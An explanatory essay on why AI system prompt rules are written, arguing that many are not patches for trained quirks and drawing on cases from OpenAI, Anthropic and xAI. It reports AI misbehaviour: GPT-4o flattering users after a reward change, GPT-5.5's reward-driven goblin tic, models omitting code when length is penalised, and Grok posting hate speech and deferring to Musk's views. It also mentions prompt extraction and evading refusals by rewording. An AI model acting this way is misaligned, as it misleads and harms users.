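# Reasons for system prompt rules other than trained model quirks

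## What is a system prompt rule, and why is it read as evidence of a model's habits?

A system prompt is text that the operator of an AI product places before the conversation to instruct the model. The model's answer depends on both this text and the user's question, but most users never see the system prompt. The technology writer Drew Breunig, who analyzed a leaked copy of the prompt for Anthropic's assistant Claude in May 2025, compares a system prompt to a program's settings. It can set a tone, explain tools such as web search, and supply facts missing from the training data. The Claude prompt he analyzed was 16,739 words long, compared with 2,218 for the one OpenAI then used for its o4-mini model in ChatGPT.

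A rule is one instruction in a system prompt that requires, forbids or limits something, such as a ban on bullet points in refusals. Most system prompts also contain today's date, which is information rather than a rule.

Whoever runs a product writes its system prompt. Anthropic writes the one for its website and apps, and Anthropic's *System prompts* notes that updates to this prompt do not apply to the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. Those companies write their own system prompts.

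People who study these rules mostly want to learn about the model, which gets most of its behaviour from training. A language model first learns to predict text, and post-training then shapes how it behaves as an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains the model on a broad set of ideal responses, then has it answer prompts, scores the answers with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Those adjustments change the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so they persist in whichever product the model runs. A system prompt changes no weights and affects only the conversations that include it. A quirk is a behaviour that a model acquired in training and shows without being asked. Post-training can produce unwanted quirks, and a rule is one way to suppress them.

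Changing the system prompt is also a fast way to correct a model's behavior. On a Friday in April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model. By Sunday the company could see that the new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and it changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neither step involved retraining. To keep the update's improvements without the flattery, OpenAI would have had to post-train and evaluate a new version.

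That work is slow partly because training a model out of one habit disturbs others. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from 2024, Anthropic's chief executive said that fine-tuning a model to use the word "certainly" less changes a hundred other things. He also said that when a developer crudely penalises long answers, the model starts leaving out chunks of code, with a note that the rest goes here. So a company that changes a model's weights has to test everything again, and Amodei said Anthropic does not change them without introducing a new model.

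The wait for the next model can still be fairly short. OpenAI had shipped five major GPT-4o updates in about a year, each with new post-training, all under one name. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, about two months after commentators were examining the prompt for Fable 5.1. Training takes weeks or months, whereas a prompt can be changed in hours or days. Anthropic added a line to the prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, on 16 April 2026, found that it hurt the quality of the code, and had removed it by 20 April.

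### Prompt layers and what publication leaves out

A product assembles its system prompt from prompt layers, which are blocks that different people write separately. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the order for Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own machine. A system message comes first, then the tool definitions, then instructions for the particular model. A description of file permissions and network access follows, then any instructions the user has saved in a configuration file, then a note of the folder the agent is working in. The user's request comes last.

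OpenAI's server supplies the system message, while the Codex program supplies the tool definitions and the model-specific instructions. The program's code is public, but it does not include the system message. Anyone can read the model-specific instructions in that code, and readers found the April 2026 rule against mentioning goblins there.

Claude's published prompts have a similar gap. For each current model, Anthropic publishes only the version of the core prompt that some chats use when web search is off. It does not publish the versions used when web search is on. When Claude 4 came out, Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, compared the published prompt with a leaked copy. Willison (2025) found, in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, that the published text lacked the tool descriptions and that the leaked copy had 6,471 tokens (words or pieces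 of words) of instructions for the search tool alone. In the leaked prompt that Breunig examined, nearly 80 per cent of the text concerned tools. Willison (2026) notes, in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, that Anthropic also does not publish the prompts for Claude Code or its Cowork product.

A rule's absence from a published prompt does not show that the product runs without it, and the published part is probably a skewed sample. Claude 4's long, strongly worded rules against reproducing copyrighted text were in the unpublished search instructions. The published core dealt far more with manners, such as flattery, lists, and how many questions to ask at once. A reader who knew only the core would see the rules that look most like corrections of bad habits and miss a large group that lawyers seem to have written.

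### The case for reading rules as patches

A patch is a rule that a developer wrote after seeing an unwanted quirk in a model that receives the rule. Many attentive readers assume that a rule is usually a patch, and they have decent reasons.

Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, enjoyed the parts of Claude's prompts that hint at annoying behaviour the company had tried to correct, such as a rule telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to skip filler like "Of course!" and above all never to open with "Certainly". In May 2025 he extended the idea by comparing system prompts to warning signs. He reasoned that a strange sign on a fence suggests somebody once did something extremely stupid there, and that a system prompt can often serve as a list of things the model used to do before someone told it to stop. He therefore took a line discouraging Claude from asking more than one question per response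 as a hint that Claude had been too pushy in the past.

Breunig calls such rules "hotfixes", a software term for a quick repair to a product already in use. The prompt he read in May 2025 had a line that made Claude count letters one at a time, plainly a hedge against questions about the number of R's in "raspberry". Another line made it quote a puzzle's premises before answering, because models tend to treat an altered riddle as the familiar one. A month later, in *Claude's System Prompt Changes Reveal Anthropic's Priorities*, Breunig (2025) described a cycle in which the company sees a fault, suppresses it with a line in the prompt, and trains it away in the next model, after which the line can be removed. He took the disappearance of the older hotfixes from Claude 4's prompt as confirmation.

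Breunig was still reading rules this way in September 2026. Fable 5.1's prompt had gained a rule against "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) suggests the rule was added either because the overuse of "honestly" was hard to train out or because someone reported it too late for training.

The best support comes from Amanda Askell, who writes these prompts and leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character. In her interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, she said that the system prompt is easy to iterate on, and that a developer who sees issues in a fine-tuned model can potentially patch them there, which is less robust than training but faster. She also confirmed that the "Certainly" rule was written to counter a habit from training, as Willison had guessed.

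In December 2024 Askell published her working method, which Willison, in *7 posts tagged “amanda-askell”*, reproduces. She borrows it from test-driven development, the programming practice of writing the tests before the code. The developer

1. collects messages on which the model fails, meaning that its default behaviour is not what the developer wants;
2. finds a system prompt that makes the model pass;
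3. looks for messages on which the model misapplies the new prompt, and repairs the prompt;
4. adds to the tests and goes round again.

If a developer works strictly like this, every rule traces back to a message the model handled badly. Something close to this must be true for the patch reading to hold.

This comes close but falls short in a few places. Askell was giving advice on how to write good prompts, and she did not claim that every line in Claude's prompt came about this way. A failed test also need not reveal a quirk. A model that doesn't know who won a recent election fails a question about it, and adding the fact to the prompt fixes the problem. Breunig's list of lines that foil common "gotchas" includes the statement that Donald Trump is president, which the model could not have known from its training data. The third step also produces rules that address the prompt itself. Claude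 4's prompt gave the result of the 2024 election and added that Claude should not mention it unless relevant. Willison explains the addition by the tendency of models to talk about whatever their system prompts contain. Without the election result, the rule would be unnecessary.

Claude 4's system prompt has a rule against opening a reply by praising the question. Breunig lists it as a hotfix and says that OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o a month earlier clearly inspired it. If so, the failure that prompted the rule happened in another company's model. Claude may have flattered people too, as language models generally do, but Breunig's explanation does not depend on that.

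### Three claims in one

Someone who calls a system prompt rule a patch is making three claims: that the model behaves a certain way without the rule, that the developer saw this behaviour, and that the developer wrote the rule because of it. Some of these claims can be true while others are false.

Suppose a travel company runs a trip-planning assistant, and its system prompt contains the line "Do not put weather forecasts in itineraries." A reader concludes that the model kept making up forecasts and that the company added the line to stop it.

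The claim about behaviour could be false. Without the line, the model might add a forecast to perhaps one itinerary in a thousand. A manager may have written the line before launch because they imagined an angry customer in a flooded campsite.

The model may also have the habit even though the company never observed it. Suppose that without the rule, forecasts appear in one itinerary out of five, but nobody at the company has ever run the assistant without it because it came with a template they bought. The rule suppresses a real quirk by luck, so our reader is right that the model has the quirk but wrong that the company observed it.

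Alternatively, only the claim about motive may be false. In that case, staff saw the forecasts in testing, thought them charming and left them alone. Six months later, the company licensed weather data under a contract that bars it from showing forecasts outside a paid page, and a lawyer asked for the rule. The company will delete the rule when the contract lapses, whether or not the model still has the habit.

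A rule is a patch only if the model has the behaviour, the developer saw it, and the developer wrote the rule because of it. The probability of a patch is therefore the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given both. A reader who is fairly confident of each step, and gives each a 75 per cent chance, should put the whole at about 42 per cent. This lower figure matters to a reader who wants to explain why the company wrote the rule, but someone about to use the same model through the API without the rule only needs to know how likely the behaviour is to be real.

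Sometimes a developer confirms all three. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic explains that wordiness was a quirk of Claude Opus 4.7 and that it added word limits to the prompt to reduce it. It withdrew that line on 20 April. The line was also in the prompt for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but it was a patch only for Opus 4.7, since Anthropic describes the wordiness as a trait that set that model apart from its predecessor.

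Against the patch stand six rival explanations:

- A law, a lawsuit or a company policy may demand the rule, however the model behaves.
- The developer may be guarding against a misuse or accident that has not happened yet.
- The rule may be a leftover, written for an earlier model and kept after the reason for it has gone.
- It may be boilerplate, standard wording that someone copied from another prompt, product or guide without a fresh reason.
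- It may set a tone, where the model's default was acceptable and the developer simply preferred another.
- It may supply a fact, or tell the model how to handle one, because training could not have provided it.

A rule can have several of these reasons and also be a patch for a model's habit. Claude's prompts have long discouraged bullet points, and Willison reads the rule as a sign of how strongly language models tend to use lists. The version for Fable 5.1, which Breunig compares with its predecessor, gives another reason, that formatting makes the tone too formal in a friendly or emotional chat. Both can be true, because the developer would not need the rule if the model didn't tend to use lists, and would not write it without a view about tone. In such a case, it is more useful to ask which cause, if it went away, would lead the developer to delete the rule than to ask which is the real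 one.

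## What have developers said about why they wrote particular rules?

Companies have publicly explained particular rules only a handful of times. Outsiders otherwise have to guess why a rule was written, and these explanations are the only direct way to check their guesses. The most complete explanations describe how the model behaved, how the developer noticed, which models received the rule, and what happened afterwards.

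### A habit traced to its reward

In April 2026, people reading the public code for Codex saw that the instructions for GPT-5.5 twice banned talk of "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless the user's query clearly called for it. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* raised the idea of canary words, which a developer plants in a prompt to detect tampering, but judged that random words would work better. Some people suspected a publicity stunt. Barron Roth, a Google employee, then posted logs from agents running on GPT-5.5. At least one agent had written "goblin" several times in a day, apparently where a person might write "thingy". Nick Pash, who works on Codex at OpenAI, replied that this was "indeed one of the reasons" for the rule and denied that the rule was marketing.

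OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, explains the history. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked them to include the word. Staff found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI gives no starting rate, so the word may still have been rare. The company was not especially alarmed at the time.

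Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they occurred. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for one of these, "Nerdy", included an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

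This was inconclusive, because a playful prompt could produce playful metaphors even if training had not encouraged them. OpenAI next examined reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training in which reward signals score the model's answers. It compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets.

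That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked mentions with and without the prompt during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. The company attributes this to a feedback loop in which some of the playful answers that earned high rewards contained goblins, the model then mentioned goblins more often, and some of its answers were used as examples in later training. When staff searched the training examples for GPT-5.5, they found many goblins and gremlins.

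OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. When employees tried the new model in Codex, they immediately noticed that it mentioned goblins, and the company added the rule. The rule therefore meets all three criteria for a patch.

The evidence is strongest on where the habit came from. OpenAI reports that mentions in production rose above GPT-5.4's level with GPT-5.5, even without the Nerdy personality. For Codex, it relies on what employees noticed and gives no figure for how often goblins appeared before or after the rule. The rule's list of animals does fit the story well. It names raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which the search of the training data had also turned up as tics, and leaves out frogs, most of which were legitimate.

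A developer can know about a habit for months without thinking it needs a rule. OpenAI's figures show that the word was spreading by GPT-5.1 and was even more common in GPT-5.4. The website Random Chaos reported that the prompts for earlier models in the same Codex file lack the ban, and wrongly concluded that the behaviour had emerged specifically in GPT-5.5.

OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex with the goblin lines deleted from GPT-5.5's instructions. It would be unlikely to do that if a law or contract required the rule.

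### One model's patch in another model's prompt

OpenAI put the goblin rule in the instructions for the model that had the habit. Anthropic was less careful with the word limits it added to Claude Code the same month.

Anthropic starts tuning Claude Code for a new model several weeks before release. Opus 4.7 was wordy, which helped it with hard problems but used more output tokens. Anthropic addressed this through training, the way the product displays the model's thinking, and the prompt. A new rule in the prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, "unless the task requires more detail". Anthropic found no harm in weeks of internal testing and shipped the rule with the new model.

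Users were already complaining that Claude Code had got worse. Some of the decline came from two earlier changes, a lower default for how long the model thinks and a bug that kept discarding its previous reasoning. The overlap made each cause hard to isolate. While investigating, Anthropic ran further ablations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, with a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic then withdrew the limits and said that they had made Claude Code worse in combination with other prompt changes.

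A drop of that size on one evaluation could be partly chance, and Anthropic gives no margin of error, though seeing it in two models makes chance less likely. The figure also measures only the drop in performance, and Anthropic has not said how much shorter the rule made the answers.

The limits were a real patch, but they could have misled readers because two older models also received them. Someone who read Claude Code's prompt while using Sonnet 4.6, during the four days the limits were in force, could easily have concluded that Sonnet 4.6 rambled. But the rule would have read the same whether that model was wordy or terse.

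A reader needs to know which model a patch was meant for before inferring anything from it about a particular model. Anthropic does not say why all three models received the line. It seems to have been an oversight, because Anthropic has now told its developers to restrict a change meant for one model to that model. It also promised to test every change to Claude Code's prompt on each model separately.

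### When the prompt is the problem

In both of these cases, the problem began in the model and the rule came afterwards. The order was reversed on 8 July 2025, when Grok, the assistant that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler".

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation that an update late on 7 July accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI ran ablations and other experiments to find which instructions caused the behavior, and identified three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another required it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the last required engaging, human replies that did not repeat the original post. Together, xAI said, they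 led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce users' existing leanings, including hate speech.

The ban on repeating the original post looks like a patch for a version of Grok that parroted the posts it answered, and perhaps an earlier version did. xAI gave a detailed account of how the lines had affected Grok in July but did not explain why anybody had written them. Outsiders could not look up the reason either, since Willison found that the politically-correct line did not appear in the history of the prompts xAI had published until then.

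Within days xAI explained more rules, this time ordinary corrections to the behavior of its new model, Grok 4. Willison (2025) quotes the company's statement, which describes two faults. Grok 4 has no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the internet and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. When a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that as an xAI product it should find out what the company or its owner, Elon Musk, had said.

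Outsiders had documented the second fault before xAI wrote a rule against it. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) first reported on 11 July that several users had reproduced it. When asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, Grok 4 searched Musk's posts and cited his position in its reasoning, but it did not consult his views when asked about the best type of mango. The system prompt did not instruct it to do this, and called for sources from all sides on contentious topics. Willison guessed that the model inferred it should consult Musk's views because xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. xAI later gave nearly the same explanation.

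The Decoder found that by 13 July a developer had left a comment inside the prompt. The developer wrote that relying on the public statements of Grok's makers was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Prompts rarely contain both the reason for a rule and a sign that the rule is temporary. Two days later, xAI announced new wording requiring responses to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of past Grok, Musk or xAI.

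xAI wrote a separate rule for the surname problem. When a user asks about Grok's identity or preferences, the model should distrust what third parties have written about it and avoid searching. According to Willison, xAI later added the words "even when asked", presumably because some users had asked Grok to search.

The Musk rule is a patch, since people saw the behaviour without the rule and xAI wanted to fix the model itself. The surname rule is harder to classify. Grok 4 did have a habit of searching for facts about itself, but the embarrassing answer also required a search tool and many online jokes about what Grok had done on 8 July. If the old instructions had not come back by accident, the same search would have found something less embarrassing, and xAI might never have written a rule.

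OpenAI's trouble with flattery in April 2025 shows that a developer's own explanation can be mistaken. On the morning after the prompt fix, Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the company had launched GPT-4o's update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) compares the two versions, using copies that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted. The new prompt replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking" with one to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

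OpenAI later confirmed that the line about vibes did not cause the flattery, as Willison noted in an update. Other people had noticed that the line was in the prompt long before the flattery began. The comparison had suggested the line was to blame because it encouraged the model to mirror people, the model had been mirroring people, and an employee had blamed the system message. Fortune (2025) reported the same two wordings but warned that the problem probably went deeper than a few words of the prompt.

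In its 2 May account, OpenAI attributed the flattery to training. The update had combined several changes that each looked good alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt before launch that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery, and users in a small trial had liked the new version.

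The line against flattery was therefore a patch, which OpenAI used until it had restored the previous model. McLaughlin was right that the new prompt was a remedy but wrong about the problem it addressed. He wrote within hours of the fix, before anyone had finished investigating, so his statement deserves less weight than an account the company publishes after examining its training data.

### A whole prompt explained line by line

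Askell explained the Claude 3 system prompt in a thread that was not a response to any scandal. She gave two general purposes for a system prompt, which are to supply "live" information such as the date and to let the company adjust behaviour after training "until the next finetune". Willison (2024), in *The Claude 3 system prompt, explained*, linked to her thread on 7 March 2024, when the prompt was still short enough to discuss in full. The sociologist Carrigan (2024), in *What makes Claude Claude?*, reproduced her comments together with the prompt.

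Her reasons for the individual parts are more varied than that suggests.

| Part of the prompt | Askell's reason | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's name, its maker and the date | Claude should know these if a user asks | Live information |
| The date its knowledge ends, and how to answer questions about later events | Users send their questions after that date | Live information, with a rule for handling it |
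| Short answers to very simple questions, thorough ones to complex questions | To stop Claude rambling on simple questions | Patch |
| Help with expressing widely held views, even if Claude disagrees | Claude refused right-wing tasks a bit more often than left-wing ones | Patch |
| No stereotyping, including of majority groups | Claude was less likely to recognise harmful stereotypes of majorities | Patch |
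| Careful answers on controversial topics, without implying that both sides are reasonable | The line on widely held views could make Claude too even-handed about fringe positions | Repair to the prompt |
| Willingness to help with all sorts of tasks, and markdown formatting for code | Claude is helpful, and should write code this way | Policy |
| No mention of the prompt unless relevant | To stop Claude telling users about it at every opportunity | Repair to the prompt |

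Three of the eight parts correct a habit of the model. Askell says that Anthropic "found" two of these habits, which means somebody had looked, though she gives no numbers. She says only that the line about rambling was a nudge, so the evidence that Claude 3 rambled is slightly weaker.

Two other parts exist because of the prompt itself. The line on controversial topics offsets a side effect of the line on widely held views, so if Anthropic had deleted the line on widely held views, it could have deleted both. A reader who took the line on controversial topics as a patch would have concluded that Claude 3 was prone to false balance, but Askell attributed that problem to the wording of the line on widely held views. The request not to mention the prompt is likewise needed only because there is a prompt. It could arguably count as a patch, since the tendency to talk about whatever is in the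 prompt comes from the model. Askell rejected the obvious guess that the request was meant to keep the prompt secret, noting that anybody can extract a system prompt with little effort.

Rules that patch a model's behavior also reflect some policy choices. Anthropic wanted Claude to treat requests from the political left and right alike. A company with no view on this could have seen the same refusals and not added a rule.

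Readers can also correctly identify what a line does without learning why it was written. The second part of the prompt had Claude answer as "a highly informed individual" from August 2023 would. The Decoder's *Why Anthropic's Claude 3 seems more human than other chatbots* suggested that this phrase led Claude to imitate self-awareness. It may have had that effect, but Askell said it was meant to help the model handle questions asked after its training.

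On the Lex Fridman Podcast later in 2024, Askell explained why a newer Claude prompt barred the model from claiming to present objective facts. While drafting that passage, she had tried to make Claude more neutral, and it had responded by talking about how objective it was, so she added the restriction to stop this. Outsiders could not have seen this behaviour because it came from a draft that Anthropic never released.

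She also explained the history of the "Certainly" rule. It listed several other affirmations because Claude would switch to another one if it could not say "certainly". Later training reduced the habit and Anthropic removed the line, as her remark about the next finetune suggested it would.

### Which rules developers explain

Apart from Askell's, nearly all of these explanations came after a rule had become a joke or an embarrassment. OpenAI wrote about goblins after they had become a meme, and Anthropic wrote about word limits after users had complained about the quality of its product. xAI gave three explanations within six months in 2025, the third in July. *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* recounts that in February the company blamed a former OpenAI employee for a change that made Grok disregard sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, after Grok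 began raising claims of white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification".

In one of those earlier explanations, xAI disowned an employee's reason for changing the prompt. Igor Babuschkin of xAI, whom Willison quotes, said that the employee had thought the change would help and had made it without asking anybody at the company.

Developers' explanations can make patches seem more common than they are. A company may readily explain a patch for a strange model habit, because the habit makes a good story and telling it does the company little harm. It has little reason to write about a line that a lawyer asked for or that somebody pasted in from an old template. Suppose a prompt contains 100 rules, 30 of them patches, and the company explains one in five of the patches but only one in fifty of the other rules. It will explain six patches and,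 on average, 1.4 other rules. Patches would then make up about 81 per cent of the explained rules but only 30 per cent of the rules in the prompt.

Rules that did harm are probably over-represented too. If the word limits in Claude Code had worked as Anthropic hoped, the company would have had no reason to publish the ablation, and few people would know which model the limits were for.

This is less of a problem with Askell's thread, because she went through the entire prompt and explained the dull lines as well as the interesting ones. By her account, fewer than half of the prompt's parts corrected a habit from training. That prompt dates from early 2024 and had only eight parts, too few to estimate the rate for current prompts, which run to thousands of words.

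## When does a rule come from law, litigation or company policy?

Companies rarely explain the rules their lawyers ask for, so outsiders have to infer a legal origin from a rule's wording, its date and any evidence disclosed in court. Copyright is the best area for doing this. Music publishers have been suing Anthropic over song lyrics since October 2023, and the partly redacted court files describe how the company tries to stop Claude from reproducing the lyrics.

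### The copyright rules in Claude Fable 5.1

The prompt Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 has a long new section on copyright, which Willison quotes. Claude must not reproduce song lyrics, poems, or passages from books and articles, even in part. The ban covers a chorus, a song's last lines, a melody written out note by note, and lines that a user pastes in one at a time and describes as their own song. After refusing such a request, Claude must also refuse narrower or reworded versions for the rest of the conversation, and offer to describe or analyse the work instead.

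Lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are exempt, so Claude may recite a Shakespeare sonnet or a Keats ode. It must judge the work's date from its own knowledge, ignore the user's claims about the date, and refuse when unsure.

This exemption is the best evidence in the rule of its origin. If Anthropic had been trying to cure a habit of reciting verse, it would have had no reason to allow Keats but not Bob Dylan. The difference between them is copyright. In the United States, copyright in a work published in the 1920s lasts 95 years, so the cut-off moves forward every January. A cut-off of 1929 was right in 2024, but by September 2026 works from 1929 and 1930 were free to copy too. Anthropic may have wanted a margin of safety, or somebody may have reused an old date. Either way, the year comes from copyright law rather than from Claude's behaviour.

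The next part of the prompt covers pictures, including any that Claude draws by writing code. It forbids Claude to draw any known character, mascot or brand figure, on the grounds that copyright covers the character itself and a new pose or colour does not make it original. Anthropic's example is a parent who wants a birthday banner with a blue hedgehog running very fast. In the example answer, Claude recognises Sonic, declines to draw him, and offers a skateboarding axolotl. Willison sent the same request and got nearly the same reply, including the axolotl. His test confirms that Claude follows the example closely, but it doesn't show what Claude would have drawn without the rule.

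Willison guesses that Anthropic had not worried about characters before because it has no dedicated image generator, and that Fable may now draw well enough for characters to matter. If so, the rule came after Fable got better at drawing, but the argument about poses and colours is still a legal one.

### Did a new lawsuit cause the lyrics rule?

On 28 August 2026, Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sued Anthropic and two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann, in a federal court in California. Their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Sony Music Publishing, 2026) alleges that Anthropic took their lyrics from pirated books and from websites, trained Claude on tens of thousands of their songs, and now supplies copies to users. *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft* (Hong, 2026) reports that the publishers want up to $150,000 per song. Anthropic replied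 that training is "a transformative fair use", meaning a use that American copyright law allows without permission (ChannelNews, *Sony And Warner Sue Anthropic Over Alleged Music Piracy*).

Willison wrote about the new prompt on 2 September, five days after the filing, and doubted that the timing was a coincidence. He inferred this from the dates and did not cite any statement by Anthropic about why it added the rule.

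The dates are weak evidence in this case because there were so many filings. Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers file amended lyrics lawsuit against Anthropic* (2026) lists a second suit from the original publishers in January 2026, a suit from the music company BMG in March, and an expanded version of the original complaint that the publishers proposed in May and filed in July. If Anthropic had published a new lyrics rule at any time in those eight months, it would have come within about two months after a filing. The prompt also came with a new model. If Anthropic starts tuning its chat apps weeks before a release, as it does with Claude Code, it had probably written most of this prompt before 28 August, although it may have known that a suit was coming.

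The ban was also older than the lawsuit. In May 2025, 15 months before Sony and Warner Chappell sued, Willison examined the leaked search instructions for Claude 4, which already prohibited quoting lyrics "in ANY form (exact, approximate, or encoded)". The September prompt put a ban into the published core and extended it to drawings. A suit about lyrics and sheet music does not explain the extension to drawings, including the hedgehog.

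The rule's content fits the litigation better than its date does. Sony and Warner Chappell complain that anyone can get round Claude's safeguards by "re-prompting", and the instruction to keep refusing reworded requests would prevent that. But Anthropic had already accused the first group of publishers of using this tactic in the earlier case. Litigation over lyrics in general probably shaped the rule, but the August suit is only one possible trigger.

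### What a court-approved agreement required

The link between a legal duty and a safeguard is better documented in the first case, which Concord, Universal and ABKCO brought over about 500 songs. The publishers asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would bind Anthropic until the court decided the case. Among other things, they wanted Anthropic to keep its "guardrails", the measures it uses to prevent Claude from infringing copyright in its answers. The two sides reached an agreement on that part, and Judge Eumi Lee approved their *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) on 2 January 2025.

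Under the agreement, Anthropic has to maintain its existing guardrails and apply them to the inputs and outputs of new models and products. It can change them as long as they do not become materially less effective. While the case lasts, the publishers can notify Anthropic in writing that the guardrails are failing. Anthropic must then investigate and either explain how and when it will fix the problem or state clearly that it won't. The court can enforce the agreement. Anthropic admitted no fault, and the two sides left open whether it may train on the lyrics.

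The agreement does not mention system prompts. *Declaration of Jared Kaplan* (Kaplan, 2024), a sworn statement by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives some detail about the guardrails. Kaplan says that the principles Anthropic uses to train Claude include one against copyright infringement, that Claude is further trained not to repeat copyrighted text, and that there are filters for the 500 songs. Much of his description is blacked out, so the measures could include a prompt without the public knowing. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Agrees to Enforce Copyright Guardrails on New AI Tools* describes the guardrails as filters on responses.

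The agreement with the publishers therefore requires a result but lets Anthropic choose how to achieve it. Anthropic could satisfy it with a filter and no prompt rule. But if a line in the prompt does contribute, Anthropic has to be careful about deleting it. Suppose the next Claude never recited lyrics, even when users asked repeatedly. The line would be useless, but a cautious lawyer might keep it until somebody had proved that the overall protection was just as good without it. A reader who saw the line in the prompts for three successive models could easily conclude that all three tended to recite lyrics.

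The agreement also explains only why Anthropic keeps its guardrails, because Anthropic had built them before the agreement. Kaplan says that some were working before the publishers sued. His example is from 3 October 2023, about two weeks before the suit, when Claude cited copyright in refusing to give the full lyrics of "Chasing After You" to a user apparently connected to the publishers. He says that Anthropic later added guardrails and improved the old ones. In their *Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers call the guardrails "after-the-fact". Kaplan and the publishers could both be right if they are describing different guardrails.

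The leaked Claude 4 prompt contains the closest thing to a stated legal reason for a rule. It limits quotation from search results partly "to ensure legal compliance". When a user asks whether something is fair use, Claude must explain the term in general and say that it is not a lawyer. It must also never apologise for or admit to copyright infringement, even if a user accuses it. That rule may respond to a real habit, since language models apologise readily when accused, but a company facing lawsuits has an obvious reason to forbid this admission in particular.

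### Publishers read guardrails as evidence too

The publishers in the first case made much the same inference from guardrails that Willison makes from warning signs. They argued that Anthropic had built its guardrails before anyone sued, which implied that it knew Claude was giving out lyrics (Complete Music Update, *Anthropic's own guardrails revive full copyright lawsuit from litigious music publishers*). Anthropic had objected that guardrails do not prove infringement (Complete Music Update, *Guardrails aren't proof of infringement says Anthropic*, 2025).

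Judge Lee let the claim proceed in October 2025 for a narrower reason. As Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains, the publishers alleged that the guardrails let Anthropic analyse what users asked and what Claude answered, and that this alerted the company to the copying. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true. The publishers have since dropped the claims that depended on Anthropic's knowledge, so they never had to prove that the company knew.

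This reasoning does not apply to a system prompt. A filter that checks answers for lyrics can record how often it finds them, but a line in a prompt collects no information. A developer can write that line without ever having seen a model produce a lyric.

### Reciting on request and reciting unasked

A lyrics rule would still be pointless for a model that could not produce lyrics. Claude learned lyrics in training, so the rule does respond to a result of training, and it is fair to ask why it is not a patch.

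A model's ability to reproduce song lyrics comes from two stages of training. While learning to predict text, a model can memorise passages that appear many times in its data, and popular lyrics appear all over the internet. Kaplan calls this memorisation an "unwanted effect" and says that Anthropic removes duplicate texts to reduce it. Post-training then teaches the model to do what users ask, so a model that has memorised "I Will Survive" will produce the words for anyone who requests them.

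A quirk, by contrast, appears without being requested, and nobody who used GPT-5.5 for coding wanted the goblins. People who ask for song lyrics do want them. Accurate lyrics are the best answer to that request, and they are a problem only because of copyright. Sony and Warner Chappell cite a conversation from Anthropic's early research data in which a human rater chose an answer with the accurate lyrics of "Hallelujah" over one with inaccurate lyrics. Kaplan says the data came from a research project and was not used to turn the model into a conversational product. Even so, the rater was judging helpfulness and sensibly preferred the accurate lyrics.

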